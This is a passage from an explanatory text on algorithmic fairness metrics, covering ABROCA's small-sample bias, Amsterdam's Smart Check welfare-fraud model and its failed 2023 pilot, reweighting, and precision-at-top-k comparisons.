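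The absolute value matters when the curves cross. Suppose a model had Model G's curve for girls and Model J's for boys. At low false positive rates, it would find a larger share of the boys who need help, and at high rates, a larger share of the girls. The difference in AUC would be zero because these two gaps cancel out, but ABROCA would be 0.095 because it adds them together.

ABROCA doesn't show which group is worse off, or whether the gap occurs at a threshold anyone would use. Like AUC within a group, it also stays the same when all of one group's scores shift by the same amount, so detecting such a shift requires xAUC or a calibration plot for each group.

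Small samples also inflate ABROCA, because it counts every chance difference between the curves as positive, so the differences can't cancel out. If the true curves are identical and each group has 50 positives, the two groups' estimated true positive rates will differ by about eight percentage points on average where the true rate is 50%. Borchers and Baker (2024) confirmed in simulations, reported in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, that chance inflates the measure even when there is no real difference. ABROCA's distribution is also heavily skewed, and how skewed it is depends on the sample size, the gap in AUC and how rare the event is.

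An ABROCA of 0.05 may therefore be evidence of bias in a large dataset but could easily arise by chance in a small one. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) proposes a significance test, since researchers already use ABROCA to compare models statistically. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that track what students know, uses a permutation test like the one Atif and Giudici ran on the mortgage data. The test shuffles the group labels 200 times and counts how often the shuffled labels give an ABROCA at least as large as the real one.

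The audit also reports bootstrap intervals, but doesn't treat an interval above zero as evidence of bias. ABROCA can't be negative, so its bootstrap values are too high when the true difference is close to zero. The permutation test avoids that error, but the audit includes groups with as few as 20 students, and the test could easily miss a serious disparity in a group that small.

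## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: fairness in tests and in a live pilot

Amsterdam built a risk model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating. The city left out sensitive features, tested the model for bias and corrected the bias it found. In a later pilot with real applicants, the model was biased in the opposite direction.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published the story in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model. European privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, warns that the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results,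 so small differences in the figures below don't mean much.

### What the model predicted

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over this first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

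The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which could mean an honest mistake as well as fraud. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56, but a flag didn't automatically lead to rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the case really needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

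Smart Check used 15 features, including past benefits, assets, housing situation and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation, so a caseworker's prejudice could have affected who was in the data and how they were labelled.

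### Four ways to count wrongful flags

The city judged fairness mainly by the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in their group, not only by the negatives as in the false positive rate. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
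| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse in the first three rows. In the last row Dutch applicants did worse, because flags on them were more often mistakes. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigating. By Chouldechova's identity, that difference accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates.

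Officials chose the second row because they wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. The aim is sensible, but the measure is flawed when base rates differ. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group in this data, the city would have called it fair. But it would have flagged 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had done nothing wrong.

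### The first test

The city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then checked the applications it had flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. For people with a non-Western nationality, the risk was nearly twice that of people with a Western one. (In a bias test of another model, described in Openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, the city counted Turkey and most of Africa, Asia and Latin America as non-Western.)

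The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers erred in the other direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The caseworkers' bias might have caused the model's. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, those investigations would have found errors less often, and a model trained on the results would have learned to treat features common among Dutch applicants as signs of low risk. Alternatively, caseworkers may have been too quick to record errors by migrants, and the model may have reproduced that bias. The city's totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

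### Reweighting the past cases

To correct the bias by nationality, the city gave some past cases more weight than others and trained the model again. The standard method sets each weight to the number of cases there would be if nationality and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Take 100 made-up investigations, 60 of Western applicants and 40 of non-Western ones:

| | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
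|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigating | 24 | 30 | 1.25 |
| Western, did not | 36 | 30 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, needed investigating | 26 | 20 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, did not | 14 | 20 | 1.43 |

Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 65% of the non-Western cases needed investigating. After weighting, both figures were 50%. The city's weights went in the same directions as the weights used here.

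If a logistic regression includes nationality as a feature, these weights multiply every Western applicant's odds by 1.5 and every non-Western applicant's by 0.54. A threshold of 0.56 then flags Western applicants whose original risk was above 46% and non-Western applicants whose original risk was above 70%. Neither group's AUC changes. Smart Check didn't include nationality, so reweighting could only work indirectly, by changing how much the other features counted.

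On the old applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. It also looked better than the caseworkers, with 20% higher accuracy in the city's internal tests.

However, the gap in the share of flags that were mistakes (the last row of the first table) grew substantially. Differing base rates make it impossible to equalize every measure at once, but a poor model can still improve on several, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. A trade-off was likely here because flags on non-Dutch applicants were already the more reliable ones, and after the correction, flagging them took stronger evidence. Reweighting also widened the gap between full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often, and people without children. The city hadn't checked for bias against parents.

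Overall accuracy is a poor guide to what reweighting does. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tried it on 3,000 sets of simulated data with six types of model, and it never changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The errors moved a good deal between groups:

- When a minority of 20% had a higher base rate than the majority (13.5% against 10%), the share of its positives that a logistic regression missed rose from 31% to 37%.
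- When the minority had a lower base rate (7% against 10%), the share of its members flagged rose from 4.7% to 6.4%.

The first change is harmful if a flag leads to medical care, and the second if it leads to an investigation. In the first case, about three quarters of the narrowing of the gap in miss rates came from a rise in the minority's rate, and only a quarter from a fall in the majority's. Ionescu and colleagues used accurate labels throughout, but they point out that shifting the errors this way may be the right correction if the labels are biased.

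### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The pilot lasted from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to August according to the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam.

The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. The reporters found that applicants with children were at greater risk too.

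The reporters also found that the model sent more applications to investigators than caseworkers had, and was barely more likely to be right about them. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts can't both be right, because if investigations increased and the share that found something stayed the same, false positives must have increased too. The reporters' account is better supported because they had the pilot's totals, but neither comparison is strong. According to their methodology, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no current caseworker decisions to compare it with, but the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside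 the model.

It's also unclear how much of the new bias was due to chance. Caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. At that rate, 1,600 applications would lead to about 112 flags, perhaps 56 of them wrong. If half the applicants were women, a 22% difference would mean about 31 women and 25 men were wrongly flagged, which could easily happen by chance. But the model flagged more people than caseworkers did. If it wrongly flagged 480, about 264 would be women and 216 men, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

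In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, explained that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The team had wanted another 12 months of testing. Groot Wassink later told the council it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The council agreed to end the project the following April. By the city's estimate, it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

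### Why the correction didn't last

The threshold was part of the problem. More than half of the cases in the training data needed investigating, because caseworkers had already picked them as suspicious. The share among all applicants is far lower. If the training share was 50% and the true share among new applicants was 7%, a new applicant with a score of 0.56 had only about a 9% chance of needing investigation. The score would have had to be about 0.93 for an even chance.

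Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have fixed the excess flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and a fall in the base rate doesn't account for it. If the corrected model had kept the same false positive rates, a lower base rate in both groups would have shifted the bias back against non-Dutch applicants, who had the higher false positive rate.

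A change in the applicants themselves could account for it. Because the model couldn't see nationality, the correction had to balance features that were common in one group against features that were common in the other. Suppose the corrected model flags people for two reasons, many past addresses or unclear assets, and nobody has both:

| Blameless applicants flagged | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
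| Old data: many addresses | 5% | 15% |
| Old data: unclear assets | 15% | 5% |
| **Old data: total** | **20%** | **20%** |
| New data: many addresses | 5% | 15% |
| New data: unclear assets | 30% | 10% |
| **New data: total** | **35%** | **25%** |

Suppose unclear assets became twice as common in both groups, perhaps because the application form changed. Dutch applicants would then be wrongly flagged more often, even though the model stayed the same. The published figures don't show that this happened in Amsterdam, but the example shows why equal errors on old data are a weak guarantee, especially when the old data contain so few cases.

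The city could have learned more before the pilot by correcting the model on one year's applications and testing the correction on the next year's. Even then, a change during the pilot could have made the model less fair.

### The objections, and the case for trying

The Participation Council, a panel of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city, opposed Smart Check from the start. In March 2022 it told the city to stop the experiment. Its members objected to processing so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and to treating year of birth as a sign of risk. They also wanted more democratic control over how the city used algorithms. In response, the developers removed age and some other features, but they continued with the project. City council members heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

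Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that reweighting by nationality couldn't protect people who belong to more than one group. For example, suppose there are four groups of equal size, and the model wrongly flags 20% of migrant women, 10% of migrant men, 10% of Dutch women and 20% of Dutch men. The rate is then 15% for migrants, Dutch people, women and men alike. Testing nationality and sex separately would show no bias, even though migrant women are wrongly flagged twice as often as migrant men. Testing every combination would reveal the difference, but with 1,600 applications many of the groups would be tiny.

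Officials had a reasonable case for trying the model. The city visited every applicant at home until 2007, and even after that its investigators bothered many people who had done nothing wrong. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. It also argued in the register that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

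Discrimination continued after the pilot stopped, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and said the council had always said so. The caseworkers' bias is a good reason to test them as strictly as models, but not a reason to use this model, because the pilot didn't show that it was fairer or more accurate than they were. The city has promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has repeatedly postponed it.

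Better results would not have satisfied some opponents. *Amnesty International* (van Trigt, 2026), an article in the Dutch magazine Binnenlands Bestuur, reports that the human rights organisation wants to ban governments from using risk-profiling algorithms, and wants agencies to stop using them now. Safeguards may not win over benefit recipients either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly, and those affected still fundamentally rejected it.

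### When the number of checks is fixed

Amsterdam flagged everyone above a fixed score, so the number of investigations could rise when the applicants changed. The city could instead have sent investigators only as many applications as they had time for, say the 100 with the highest scores each month. A model used this way should be judged by its precision at top k, the share of the k highest-scoring applications that are positives. With k fixed, the model with the highest precision also finds the most positives, because the true positive rate is precision × k / n_pos, where n_pos is the total number of positives.

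AUC can move in the opposite direction. Here are ten applications ranked from the highest score to the lowest, where a plus marks one that needs investigating:

Old model: `+ + + - - - - - - +`

New model: `- + + + + - - - - -`

The old model orders 18 of the 24 positive-negative pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75, and the new one orders 20 correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. But if investigators can check only the top three applications, the old model gives them three that need investigation and the new one gives them two. The new model gained five pairs by moving up the positive that the old model had ranked last, and lost three by ranking a negative first. The loss matters much more to these investigators, because that negative uses one of their three checks.

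Precision doesn't show who is on the list, so it needs to go with each group's share of the people rightly and wrongly chosen. Suppose a city checks 100 out of 1,000 applications:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 600 | 400 |
| Need investigating | 60 | 60 |
| Rightly chosen | 24 | 36 |
| Wrongly chosen | 16 | 24 |

Precision is 60% overall and within each group, but non-Dutch people make up 40% of the applicants and 60% of those wrongly chosen. They have a serious complaint if being chosen means a visit from an investigator. If it meant a grant, the Dutch applicants would have reason to complain, because the list includes 40% of the Dutch applicants who need one, compared with 60% of the non-Dutch applicants who do.

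### Four programmes that offered help

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested how much precision is lost when the true positive rate is made equal between groups. They used data from four settings in which a limited number of places was available:

| Setting | Who or what gets priority | Groups compared |
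|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of jail, for mental health outreach | Race and ethnicity |
| San José, California | Rental buildings likely to have serious safety violations | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| El Salvador | 10,000 students likely to drop out | Students too old for their grade, and others |
| DonorsChoose, a US crowdfunding site | 1,000 classroom projects likely to go unfunded | Poorer schools, and others |

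They left the model alone and changed how many places each group got:

1. In a past set of people whose outcomes are known, work out for each person what share of their group's positives score at least as high as they do.
2. Merge the groups into one list in order of that share, and take the first k. Count how many come from each group.
3. Train the model again with newer data, and give each group that number of places in the next set of people.

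The third step is to test on people from a later period. The researchers repeated this test over several periods. Amsterdam had not tested its correction this way before the pilot.

Without the adjustment, the gaps were large. Among people in Kansas who were later jailed, the share that the selected models identified was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The adjustment made the two rates nearly equal. Results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the data, were more erratic. In all four settings, the adjustment changed precision at top k by no more than one percentage point.

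Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because the lists were short. Near the top of a ranking, the people just below the cutoff are nearly as likely to be positives as those just above it, so swapping some of them lowers precision only slightly. If 20 of the 500 places in Kansas went from white people with a 45% risk to Black people with a 42% risk, the programme would reach 0.6 fewer people who would have been jailed, and precision would fall by about 0.1 percentage points.

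They expect larger losses when an agency selects more people, or when the features predict much less well for one group. The increase in violent crime in the Broward simulations, which detained 30% of defendants, is consistent with this, but those simulations tested different fairness rules, so the comparison is loose.

The result doesn't carry over easily to Smart Check. All four settings involve help or protection, where the worst error is to miss someone in need. With equal true positive rates, Amsterdam would have caught the same share of errors by Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but the rates of wrongful investigation could still have differed. Using the method also requires knowing each person's group when allocating places, and a welfare office that used nationality to decide whom to investigate would face much the same objection as a court with race-specific thresholds.

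It would suit the algorithm de Zwart proposed instead, which would find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A false positive might then mean an unnecessary letter, and the city could check whether it was reaching the same share of eligible people in each group.
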